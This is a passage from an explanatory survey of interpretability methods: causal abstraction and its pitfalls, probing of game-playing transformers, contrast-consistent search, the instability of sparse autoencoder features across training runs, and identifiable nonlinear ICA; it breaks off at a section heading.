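The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be a rotation or even linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if φ can be any invertible function, every algorithm that solves a task matches every network that solves it. Their theorem assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs give different values in every layer, that some hidden values in each layer can produce each output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. They argue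 that these assumptions are reasonable for most networks in use.

The theorem holds because combining coordinates from two inputs usually gives a point that no single input produces. An unrestricted φ⁻¹ can send that point to any hidden values, including values that make the network produce the output the algorithm requires. The map can then work like a lookup table with one entry for each intervention.

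The researchers also trained such maps in practice, using reversible neural networks for φ. In a small network trained on hierarchical equality, linear maps matched the algorithm well in the early layers but much less well in the third, which suggested that the variables were easiest to find in the early layers. This pattern disappeared with nonlinear maps, which gave near-perfect IIA in every layer. Nonlinear maps also reached more than 80 per cent IIA on an untrained network with random weights.

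Another experiment used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The models had to continue sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Only the two largest models learned the task, but nonlinear maps matched the algorithm to models of every size. They matched it perfectly to models with random weights. The largest model began to succeed at the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map gave nearly perfect IIA from the start of training.

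A model with random weights preserves enough information about the sentence for the map to identify who receives the mango, though the model itself does not. The problem became apparent when the maps failed on test sentences with names that had not appeared in training. Held-out sentences with familiar names had not revealed it, so researchers should test a map on an untrained network and on inputs that differ systematically from its training data.

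### When a linear map creates a false variable

Limiting φ to linear maps rules out lookup tables of this kind, but a linear map can still be misleading. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding to a language model a neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect the model's output.

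Let g be this neuron's value, −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman". Let n be a quantity that the model does use, with negative values leading to a singular verb and positive values to a plural one. Both subjects are singular, so n is −1 for both. Now define new coordinates

u = g and w = n − g,

so that n = w + u. For "the man", u is −1 and w is 0. Copying u from "the woman" changes it to 1, and converting back gives n = 0 + 1 = 1. The model now expects a plural verb. The intervention makes it look as if the model uses gender to choose the number of the verb, when the gender neuron does nothing and the new coordinates have created the link.

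Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output. They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the inputs separate cleanly enough along the first direction and the second controls the output reliably enough. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

They then found real examples. In Pythia-1B, they trained a map that made a subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. The map rotated the hidden values and then applied a linear transformation to only two coordinates.

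The other example is more worrying because the variable is plausible. To add 27 and 64, a person adds 7 and 4, writes 1 and carries 1. Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, gets more than 99 per cent of such two-digit sums right, so it might well use a carry variable. No rotation revealed one, but the slightly more flexible map did. Replacing the carry of 1 in 27 + 64 with the carry of 0 from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and in one layer such replacements reliably produced the expected answer.

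However, removing the two dimensions the map had found reduced the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Of the 100 pairs of final digits, 45 require a carry, so a model that could no longer carry should have made far more mistakes. The drop was slightly larger than for two dimensions chosen at random, and language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the result does not prove that the model never uses these dimensions. But the same carry direction could also control changes by amounts other than ten, which a real carry would not produce.

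Makelov and colleagues had earlier described a narrower illusion that depends on directions with no effect on the output. Critics replied that an intervention can pass through such directions and still describe the mechanism correctly. Sutter, Yao and colleagues therefore make a different objection, which is that their maps join directions the model appears to handle separately.

### Which maps should count?

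One reply to these results is that claims about implementation were never meant to allow every possible map. Geiger and colleagues say that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted maps. Someone who permits only linear maps assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, which may be false. For example, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store symbols nonlinearly. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no large pretrained language model in which a nonlinearly represented variable had been shown to affect behaviour.

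A method that relies on this assumption can't easily test it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues observed that the IIA of linear maps rose during training at about the same time as the language model's accuracy, whereas complex maps did well throughout. They took this as an intuitive reason to favour linear maps but admitted that they couldn't justify the preference formally. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that the maps had learned part of the task.

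Geiger and colleagues give a simple example of how much the choice of maps matters. One circuit for hierarchical equality has a variable B₁ for whether the first pair match and a variable B₂ for whether the second pair match, and it answers yes when B₁ = B₂. A second circuit computes D₁, which is the same as B₁, and then computes the final answer, D₂, directly from all four objects. The second circuit never compares the second pair separately, but its variables still determine B₂, which equals D₁ if the answer is yes and the opposite of D₁ if the answer is no.

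With the right map, the two circuits therefore count as the same algorithm. But changing B₁ alone in the circuit that uses D₁ and D₂ requires fixing D₁ and replacing the rule for D₂ with one that depends only on the second pair. Whether the circuits implement the same algorithm depends on whether replacing a rule counts as an intervention on a variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that even exact agreement under interventions does not show where the network represents each variable.

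The choice of algorithm also affects what counts as a mistake. Suppose a network follows the hierarchical equality algorithm except that it treats one unequal pair as equal. It may be representing the pair wrongly, or it may be correctly computing a slightly different relation that includes the pair. The first explanation is simpler and explains why the output is wrong, but the second fits the network better. Geiger and colleagues conclude that researchers can speak of misrepresentation only if they prefer some algorithms over others that fit more exactly.

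### Two accounts of networks that multiply permutations

Besides the disputes over what the tests allow in principle, researchers have disagreed about actual networks trained to combine permutations, which are rearrangements of a fixed number of items. Five items have 120 permutations. Given permutations a and b, the network must name the permutation ab that results from doing b and then a. Mathematicians call a set of operations that can be combined and undone in this way a group, and they call the combining operation multiplication.

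Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks multiply matrices. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), they use a standard way of assigning a matrix ρ(a) to each element a of a group so that

ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).

According to their account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), computes ρ(ab) in its hidden layer, and scores each possible answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ undoes c. For the six permutations of the corners of a triangle, each ρ is a 2 by 2 matrix that rotates or reflects the triangle. The product ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹) is the identity matrix, with trace 2, for the right answer, and a reflection, with trace 0, or a rotation, with trace −1, for a wrong one. The "clock" method for modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations.

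*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander et al., 2023) reaches a different conclusion about one-layer networks trained on permutations of five and six items. It argues that the networks use cosets, which are sets of permutations that share a certain property. For example, 24 of the 120 permutations of five items move item 1 to place 3. In a simplified version of this method, one neuron checks whether the product ab is in this set. Each place has its own number. The neuron takes the number of the place whose item a moves to place 3 and subtracts the number of the place where b puts item 1. The result is zero exactly when ab moves item 1 to place 3. With enough checks of this kind, the network can identify ab without multiplying any matrices.

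The two accounts are hard to tell apart because the same weights can fit both. In the triangle example, let v be an arrow from the centre to corner 1. The arrow ρ(g)v points to wherever g moves that corner, so the six permutations give only three directions. A neuron that receives a weighted sum of this arrow's coordinates depends linearly on the matrix ρ(g), but it also has the same value for every permutation in a coset. Finding these matrices in the weights therefore doesn't show that the network multiplies them. Stander and colleagues had themselves noticed that the activity in parts of their networks was concentrated on particular matrix representations.

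They warn that the initial evidence for a circuit is only observational, and that researchers should treat a proposed mechanism as a theory until they have tested it thoroughly. In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) devised a demanding test in which they tried to turn each explanation into a proof that a given network would reach at least a certain accuracy. Anyone can measure the accuracy by running the network on all 14,400 pairs of permutations of five items, but a good explanation should make it possible to prove a bound with less computation.

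Their own explanation combined parts of the two earlier ones and added structure that both had missed. It gave a proof in about a third of the time needed to check every pair, and it guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks they had trained. They could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone.

This is good evidence that the combined account describes many of these networks more completely than the earlier accounts did. The earlier accounts may still be partly right, since a correct but incomplete description may give no useful bound. More than half of the networks fell short of the 95 per cent guarantee. Those networks may work differently, or the proof may have been too loose.

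### Readable is not the same as used

A linear probe could decode the subject's gender perfectly from the unconnected neuron in the earlier example, even though the model doesn't use that neuron. Geiger and colleagues therefore list two separate requirements for representing something, which are carrying information about it and using that information.

A probe's failure can also mislead if the probe was trained to find the wrong quantity. Li and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict legal moves in Othello. Linear probes were poor at identifying whether each square was black, white or empty, but nonlinear probes did well, so the network seemed to represent the board nonlinearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then trained linear probes to identify whether each piece belonged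 to the player about to move or to the opponent, and these were highly accurate.

The change from "black or white" to "mine or yours" matters because the two descriptions are related by multiplication. Let c be 1 for a black piece and −1 for a white one, and let t be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. Then m = ct is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Someone who knows m and t can recover the colour, since c = mt. But if all four combinations of c and t are equally common, c is uncorrelated with both m and t, so a linear probe given only m and t can predict c no better than chance. Because the network predicts moves for both players under the same rules, "mine or yours" is the more convenient description for its task.

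Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg also changed the hidden values along the directions their probes had found, to turn one player's piece into the other's. The network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, which is evidence that the network uses this information about the board. It does not show that the network would rely on the board when learning a new task, which the inductive bias probe tested in other Othello networks.

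Changing the labels may not be enough, because a network may divide up a Sudoku board differently from a person. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, presented in 2026, describes an eight-layer transformer trained on step-by-step Sudoku solutions. The network organises information about the board by rows, columns and boxes, the groups in which each digit may appear only once, rather than by individual cells.

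These two descriptions of a board are not always equivalent. Suppose the only 5s so far are in row 1, column 1 and in row 2, column 4. Moving them to row 1, column 4 and row 2, column 1 leaves the same rows, columns and boxes with a 5. A description that records only which groups contain each digit would be the same for both boards, but it would still correctly determine whether a 5 can go in any cell that is empty on both. A researcher who found that a probe could not locate the 5s might wrongly conclude that the network had no organised representation of the board.

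The paper also identifies a small set of neurons in the last layer that connect this information to the network's choice of digit. Each neuron detects when only one digit is possible in a particular cell and raises that digit's score.

### Looking for knowledge without labels

All of these probes had labels, since the researchers knew the true board. For some questions about language models, nobody has the labels. Burns and colleagues wanted to find out what a model knows without relying on what it says or on human answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes each yes-or-no question and creates one version that ends in "yes" and another that ends in "no". A probe gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training then minimises the average of

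[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first part is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for contradictory answers. The second part is small when one of them is close to zero, which discourages the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. The hope was that such a probe would find the model's own judgement of what is true.

*Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any other yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the formula equally well. For example, suppose the probe sets p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when a question contains an even number of letters, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 when the number is odd. The probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is zero, so the loss is zero, even though the probe ignores the answer to the question.

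The proof allows probes of any form. A linear probe can find only properties that the model's hidden values encode linearly, and this restriction might have excluded irrelevant ones. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested this by adding one of two random words to the end of each question. The probes often learned which word was present. When the text included the opinion of a fictional character called Alice, the probes could learn what Alice thought instead of whether the statement was true. The method tended to find whichever property stood out most in the hidden values.

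In the experiments, the researchers could tell that a probe was following Alice's opinion because they knew the right answers. Contrast-consistent search was meant for questions whose answers nobody knows. On those questions, a probe that follows a prominent opinion could have the same low loss as one that follows the truth.

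## Feature dictionaries that change from one run to the next

Like contrast-consistent search, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) works without labels, but it looks for thousands of properties at once instead of one. Training an SAE again from a different random starting point produces a partly different list of features, although many researchers have hoped that the list would match the features a language model really uses. Barez and colleagues count this instability among the main challenges for SAEs.

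### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the hidden values of a larger one, whose weights stay fixed. Let x be the hidden values at one layer for one token, which is a list of 768 numbers in the language model Pythia-160M. The encoder turns x into m activations,

f = σ(Wx + b),

where σ sets negative values to zero and, in some designs, small positive ones as well. The decoder then rebuilds x as a weighted sum of m directions:

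x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m + c.

The directions d₁ to d_m form the dictionary, and a feature is one direction together with its activation. To interpret a feature, researchers read the texts that activate it most, or ask a language model to describe what those texts have in common.

Training reduces the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖². There are usually many more directions than dimensions, so a dictionary could rebuild each x in infinitely many ways. SAEs therefore also require that only a few features are active at once. One design adds an L1 penalty proportional to the sum of the activations. Another, the top-k SAE, keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. An L1 design must also fix the length of the directions, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by lengthening them and shrinking the activations (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders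 Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*).

### Equally good dictionaries

Suppose texts about dogs, wolves, cats and lions are equally common and have these hidden values:

- dog: (3, 1, 0, 0)
- wolf: (3, −1, 0, 0)
- cat: (0, 0, 3, 1)
- lion: (0, 0, 3, −1)

An SAE can learn three features, but only one can be active at a time. It could learn separate features for dogs and wolves and a shared direction, (0, 0, 1, 0), for cats and lions. It would reconstruct dogs and wolves exactly, and cats and lions with a squared error of 1 each. Or it could learn one feature for dogs and wolves and separate ones for cats and lions. The average error is 0.5 either way, so the random seed could determine which dictionary the SAE learns. When a broad feature in one dictionary corresponds to several narrower ones in another, researchers call this feature splitting.

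Concepts that occur together create another ambiguity. Suppose every date contains a number, a text with a number but no date has hidden values (1, 0), and a text with a date has hidden values (1, 1). All three dictionaries below reconstruct both sets of values exactly, with at most two active features.

| Number direction | Date direction | How the dictionary rebuilds a date | L1 penalty for a date, with directions of length 1 |
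|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 × number + 1 × date | 2 |
| (1, 0) | (−1, 1) | 2 × number + 1 × date | 3.41 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 × date | 1.41 |

The date features in the last two rows are active on exactly the same texts, yet their directions are at right angles. All three dictionaries are equally good solutions for a top-k SAE with k = 2. An L1 penalty favours the last, which would make the result consistent between runs. But in that dictionary the number feature is inactive on dates even though dates contain numbers, a problem called feature absorption.

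### Comparing dictionaries from different seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two top-k SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 features, and both received the same eight billion tokens in the same order, so only their initial weights differed. They matched features between the two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once using the encoder weights and once using the dictionary directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

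Only 42 per cent of the features were shared. For a larger model, Llama 3 8B, and a dictionary of about 131,000 features, 30 per cent were shared. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Some of these were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description scored 0.865 out of 1 on a test of how well it identified the relevant texts.

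A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, which is a loose standard for calling two directions the same. It is still far above chance, because in 768 dimensions even the closest of 32,768 random directions to a given direction would almost always have a cosine below 0.2 with it.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that much greater consistency is possible. They also paired features one to one, but averaged the cosines of all pairs instead of applying a cut-off. For top-k SAEs with 16,384 features, trained on another layer of Pythia-160M, the average was about 0.80. It was 0.96 for the most frequently active features and 0.51 for the rarest. Paired features with similar directions also tended to have similar descriptions.

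Two dictionaries would have an average cosine of 0.80 if three-quarters of their features matched perfectly and the rest had a cosine of 0.2, so the average is not the percentage of features that recur. But the choice of measure does not explain the whole difference from Paulo and Belrose, because 83 per cent of Song and colleagues' pairs had a cosine above 0.58. Song and colleagues used smaller dictionaries, which Paulo and Belrose had found to overlap more, and selected the training settings that gave the most consistent results.

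Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between runs with an L1 penalty than with top-k. Song and colleagues found the reverse, and attribute part of the L1 design's low score to its many rarely active features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) also found the L1 design more stable. They trained 96 top-k SAEs on GPT-2, and about 52 per cent of the features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, compared with 81 per cent for an L1 design of similar sparsity. However, the L1 design explained only 83 per cent of the variance in the hidden values, compared with 89 per cent for the top-k design.

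Feature stability also varies with k, the number of features active per input. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained top-k SAEs on Pythia-70m with three seeds in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. They found that 64 per cent of features recurred in all three runs at k = 64, 56 per cent at k = 128 and only 3 per cent at k = 256. Most features at k = 256 were almost never active, but even among the others only about 16 per cent were stable.

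| Study | Rule for comparing features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | One-to-one pairing; same partner by encoder and direction, both cosines at least 0.7 | 42 and 30 per cent shared |
| Leask and colleagues | Closest direction has a cosine above 0.7 | 94 per cent matched between GPT-2 dictionaries of equal size |
| Song and colleagues | One-to-one pairing; average cosine, no cut-off | 0.80 |
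| Gerasimov and colleagues | Closest direction has a cosine of at least 0.7 in at least 95 per cent of other runs | 52 per cent stable |
| Lim and colleagues | Closest direction has a cosine of at least 0.7 in both other runs | 64, 56 and 3 per cent stable |

In the animal example, a one-to-one pairing leaves one of the three features without a partner, while the closest-direction rule matches all three. Paulo and Belrose found that this choice made little difference in practice, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. The cut-off matters more. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, raising it reduced the stable share for every design but did not change their ranking. Leask and colleagues' 94 per cent is probably due more to their SAEs, which used an L1 penalty and were often small. Several of these studies also kept the training data in the same order for every seed, which Lim and colleagues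 say probably makes features easier to match.

### Larger dictionaries

Leask and colleagues tested whether a larger dictionary only splits the features of a smaller one or also adds new ones. They trained eight SAEs on GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features, and inserted features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. A feature that reduced the reconstruction error supplied information the smaller dictionary lacked, while an increase in error meant that the smaller dictionary already contained much of the same information.

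Features in the larger dictionary tended to reduce the error if their closest match in the smaller one had a cosine similarity below 0.7. By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 features in one dictionary were new compared with a dictionary of 768, including one for the phrase "make sure". The threshold was about 0.4 for the language model Gemma 2 2B, so 0.7 does not apply to every model.

Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary. It approximated each direction by combining about four of 2,304 more basic ones. A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, became a combination of features for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. They conclude that features in large dictionaries are often not basic units, but the meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in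 the directions.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue the opposite. They assume every hidden value is an exact sum of at most K features from a fixed set. If all combinations of K features occur with sufficiently varied activations, no other well-behaved dictionary of the same size can rebuild the data with K active features. A smaller dictionary would sometimes need at least twice as many active features. They also prove that a dictionary too small to hold every feature should still recover the most common ones if its sparsity is right.

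One study trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 512 to 131,072 features on two models that turn texts into vectors for search and comparison. About 70 per cent of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in each of the five larger dictionaries. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their directions. For principal component analysis, a standard method without a sparsity rule, the share was at most 15 per cent.

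Some broad features disappeared as dictionaries grew, then returned as they grew further. For example, a feature for words beginning with "a" was harder to find in medium-sized dictionaries than in small or very large ones. This pattern vanished when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many active features as the largest, which suggests that allowing too few active features can cause splitting.

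These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that larger dictionaries only divide things more finely, but they are weaker evidence for a fixed set of basic features. If the frequency of features fell with the square of their rank, the theorem would guarantee the recovery of about √4,096 = 64 features, up to a constant factor. The experiment found about 2,900 persistent features, a number that the theory allows but doesn't predict.

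Peng and colleagues describe a feature for "transform" in a small dictionary as a mixture of simpler features from a large one, including one for the Transformers films and toys. Leask and colleagues do the reverse, treating features of a large dictionary as mixtures of simpler ones that resemble those of a small dictionary. If a, b and c are directions with c = a + b, then a = c − b, so writing one feature in terms of others doesn't show which are basic.

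### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Sparse dictionaries can be unique even if they have more directions than dimensions. The main requirement, the spark condition, is that two different codes with at most k active features never produce the same x, so any 2k directions must be linearly independent. The directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) meet the condition for k = 1. They fail it for k = 2, because (1, 1) is both the third direction and the sum of the other two.

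If the data are exact k-sparse sums from such a dictionary, a large enough random sample typically allows only one k-sparse coding, apart from the order and scale of the features, according to *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011). Song and colleagues adapt a version of this result in which

k × (number of ways to choose k of m features)²

suitable examples are enough. For 16,384 features and k = 64, this is more than 10³⁶⁰ examples. Fewer may suffice under stronger assumptions. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (2012) proves that about n log n random samples determine a basis of n directions, but language-model dictionaries are much larger than a basis.

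Real data also contain noise, so directions must not be close to dependent either. One measure is coherence, the largest absolute cosine between any two directions. A stricter condition, the restricted isometry property, requires that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse code z, where D is the matrix of directions and δ is small. Suppose two directions have a cosine of 0.99. Replacing one with the other at an activation of 1 moves x̂ by only 0.14, so a reconstruction error of that size can hide which feature was active.

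Language-model activations may violate these conditions. Features such as numbers and dates do not occur in every combination, and rare combinations may be missing from the training data. The uniqueness theorem also assumes an exact fit, but SAEs leave some of each hidden value unexplained, about 11 per cent of the variance in Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment. In Lim and colleagues' experiment with k = 256, the hidden layer had 512 dimensions. The spark condition then requires every set of 512 directions to be independent. This is the maximum possible in 512 dimensions, so it leaves no margin for noise.

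Other theorems relax some assumptions and add others. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an SAE can fully recover the true features when they are so rare that almost every input contains only one. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) allows the number of features to be unknown, but it identifies the smallest set of features that accounts for the data.

Two SAEs can have the same dictionary but different codes. For example, if both dictionaries contain the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), one SAE could represent the point (1, 1) with the third feature alone and the other with the first two. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that this can happen even when the reconstruction is good. They also prove that both the dictionary and the codes are nearly unique if the error is small, the features occur in varied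 enough combinations, and the restricted isometry property holds for the combinations that actually occur.

### The geometry behind each design

The encoder determines which sets of inputs can activate a feature. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues that every SAE design therefore assumes a particular arrangement of concepts in the hidden values. In an SAE with a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty, a feature is active wherever w·x + b is positive, which is everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. A single feature therefore can't pick out a concept that occupies a ball in the middle of the data.

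In a top-k SAE, a feature is active when its score is among the k highest. If the biases are zero, doubling the input x doubles every score and leaves the same features active, so the SAE cannot use different features for concepts that differ only in the size of x. It also allows the same number of active features for every token, although one token may involve three concepts and another a hundred.

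Both designs treat a concept as a direction, but some concepts may form curves or surfaces. Time of day, for example, might lie on a circle. Three directions 120 degrees apart can rebuild every point on that circle exactly, using at most two at a time. Three directions rotated 60 degrees from these can do the same, but none has a cosine above 0.5 with any of the originals. A comparison that requires a cosine of at least 0.7 would therefore match no features, even though both dictionaries describe the same circle.

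*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) contrasts this approach with one that treats concepts as points. In the point-based approach, the dictionary consists of landmarks along the curve, and the method rebuilds each hidden value as a weighted average of a few of them. Unlike sums of directions, which can extend indefinitely, these averages cannot extend beyond the landmarks.

### Which features recur?

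The circle illustrates the explanation that Gerasimov and colleagues propose for many unstable features. They tested it on artificial data with 100 true features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in a single plane. Features outside the plane reappeared in nearly every run. Those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though the SAEs recovered a similar plane.

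In GPT-2, the directions of unstable features from one run also gave a good approximation to the space occupied by those from another. However, that space's effective dimension was about 60 per cent of the hidden layer's, compared with 80 per cent for stable features. It is much less striking for two runs to share such a large space than to share a plane. The experiment supports the explanation but does not show that it covers every unstable feature.

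Lim and colleagues found that features with close neighbours in the dictionary were more stable across runs. They had expected the opposite, since a crowded region seems to offer more ways to choose the directions. A feature's closeness to its ten nearest neighbours predicted its stability better than any other single measurement, including how often it was active. Features matched between runs also tended to be active on the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90, so they were not just neighbours pointing in similar directions. Crowded regions may represent important concepts that every run has to cover.

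Stable features also contribute more to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable and unstable features, taking four times as many unstable ones because these were active less often. Removing the stable features still did much more harm to both. Descriptions of unstable features more often mentioned fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation.

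Stability across runs can also help distinguish the features of a trained model from those of an untrained one, which readable descriptions may not do. When the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, very few features recurred, but automatically generated descriptions could still score well.

### Attempts to make dictionaries more stable

More training helps only up to a point. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment, the share of features that almost never reappeared levelled off at about 8 per cent after ten billion tokens. They had more success when they pooled features from several runs, removed near-duplicates and started a new SAE from the features that recurred most often. After brief further training, this SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) tests a penalty on the SAE's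 weights instead.

Nelson and colleagues changed the design of the dictionary. One version allowed negative activations, so a single direction could represent two opposites. They trained it on Pythia-160M with 40 active features per token. The average cosine similarity between matched directions rose from 0.81 to 0.87, and the number of active features that two runs shared on a typical token rose from roughly 23 to 31. Reconstruction error rose by about 7 per cent.

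Another version added a more powerful encoder and a penalty on directions that nearly depend on one another. On artificial data, its codes were almost identical between runs. On Pythia-160M, it had the lowest reconstruction error of all the versions, but agreement between runs did not improve. The average cosine was 0.80, and two runs shared only about 22 active features. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the training process is the main remaining obstacle to agreement.

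### Can an unstable dictionary still be useful?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the hidden values, not a complete list of the features a model uses. That may be enough for steering, which means changing a feature's activation to alter the model's behaviour. If increasing a feature reliably makes answers more polite, the effect is real whether or not another seed would have produced the same feature. Leask and colleagues similarly recommend trying several dictionary sizes and keeping the one that works best for the task.

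Benchmark results also suggest that a less stable SAE can be as useful as a more stable one. In Nelson and colleagues' tests on Pythia-160M, the ordinary top-k SAE identified known concepts as well as the more stable version with negative activations, scoring 0.909 against 0.906. It was better at removing misleading correlations from a classifier, scoring 0.381 against 0.330. Song and colleagues found with artificial data that unstable dictionaries can also be accurate. When the SAEs had twice as many features as the data required, their best features matched the true ones with an average cosine of 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77.

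Song and colleagues accept that a single run can be useful for exploration, but they want evidence that features are stable before researchers use them to support claims about causes or safety. Stable features would also save work, because researchers could reuse the feature descriptions after retraining an SAE.

Instability matters most when a search for a feature finds nothing. A researcher who finds no feature related to deception in one dictionary might have found one with a different seed. Combining several runs helps, but Paulo and Belrose found that the share of features unique to one run fell slowly as they added more runs. Unstable features have little effect on predictions for ordinary text, but a rare behaviour may depend on rarely active features, which are the least likely to recur.

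## Assumptions and data that reduce the number of candidates

Sparse autoencoders rely on the assumption that only a few features are active at once, much as some of the orbit networks relied on a short context. Researchers have proposed many other ways to narrow down the models that fit a dataset, such as recording an extra variable, collecting observations in related pairs or carrying out experiments. They can also set a weaker goal, such as identifying the distances between latent values instead of the values themselves.

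### A second variable that changes the latents

Independent sources are not unique under unrestricted nonlinear mixing if x is all that researchers observe. Often, however, they also know when they made each observation or which class it belongs to. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, use a second variable of this kind, u, in the identifiable VAE, or iVAE. In their model, u changes the distribution of the latents and affects x only through them:

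p(x, z|u) = p(x|z) p(z₁|u) p(z₂|u) … p(zₙ|u)

The latents must be independent given u, the decoder must map different latent values to different outputs, and the noise distribution must be known.

Suppose two Gaussian latents have mean zero and variances u and u² at time u, and researchers collect data at times 1, 2 and 3. At time 1 both variances are 1, so rotating or twisting the latents leaves their joint distribution unchanged. At time 2 the variances are 2 and 4, and rotating the latents by 45 degrees would make them correlated, which the model forbids. The decoder is the same at all three times, so the same rotation would have to apply at each, and the data from time 2 rule it out.

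The proof resembles the one for label predictors, where subtracting two log probabilities removed an unknown term. Without noise, the log probability of an observation is log p(z|u) minus a term for how much the decoder stretches space near z. That term does not depend on u, so it cancels in a comparison of two times:

log p(x|u=2) − log p(x|u=1) = 0.25z₁² + 0.375z₂² + constant
log p(x|u=3) − log p(x|u=1) = 0.33z₁² + 0.44z₂² + constant

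Any other model that fits the data must have the same left-hand sides, with its own squared latents on the right. Solving the two equations for z₁² gives a weighted sum of the other model's squared latents, plus a constant. z₁² is never negative, and it is zero along a line. A weighted sum of two squares plus a constant has both properties only if the constant and one of the weights are zero. Each latent therefore matches a single latent in the other model, apart from order, sign and scale.

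In the general model, each latent's log density contains k fixed functions of that latent, with weights that depend on u. In the example, k is 1 and the function is z². The main condition is that the weights differ enough across nk + 1 values of u to give nk independent equations. The example has two latents (n = 2), so it needs three values of u. If both variances were u, the equations would determine only z₁² + z₂², and a twist would again fit the data equally well.

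This condition guarantees only that the fixed functions are identifiable up to a linear map. Separating the latents requires further conditions, which fail if u only shifts the means of Gaussian latents with a fixed variance. Rotating such latents and their means together keeps the latents independent, with the same variance, at every value of u. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that the linear mixture cannot be removed in this case.

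In simulations where the variances of the sources changed from one time segment to the next, the iVAE recovered the sources better than ordinary VAEs did. A correction to the paper later withdrew its claim that the theory also covers discrete data.

A network can also use u without modelling the latents' distribution. In *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) train a classifier to distinguish real pairs of x and u from pairs with shuffled u. The best possible classifier computes log p(x|u) − log p(x), and the differences in this quantity between values of u are the same ones the proof uses. Their u can be the time, the earlier part of a time series or any other available information.

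If the independence assumption is false, these methods can give a unique wrong answer. Suppose the real causes are z₁ and the sum z₁ + z₂, which are correlated at every time. The data are the same as before, so a perfectly trained iVAE still learns z₁ and z₂, and retraining it gives the same result.

### Pairs of related observations

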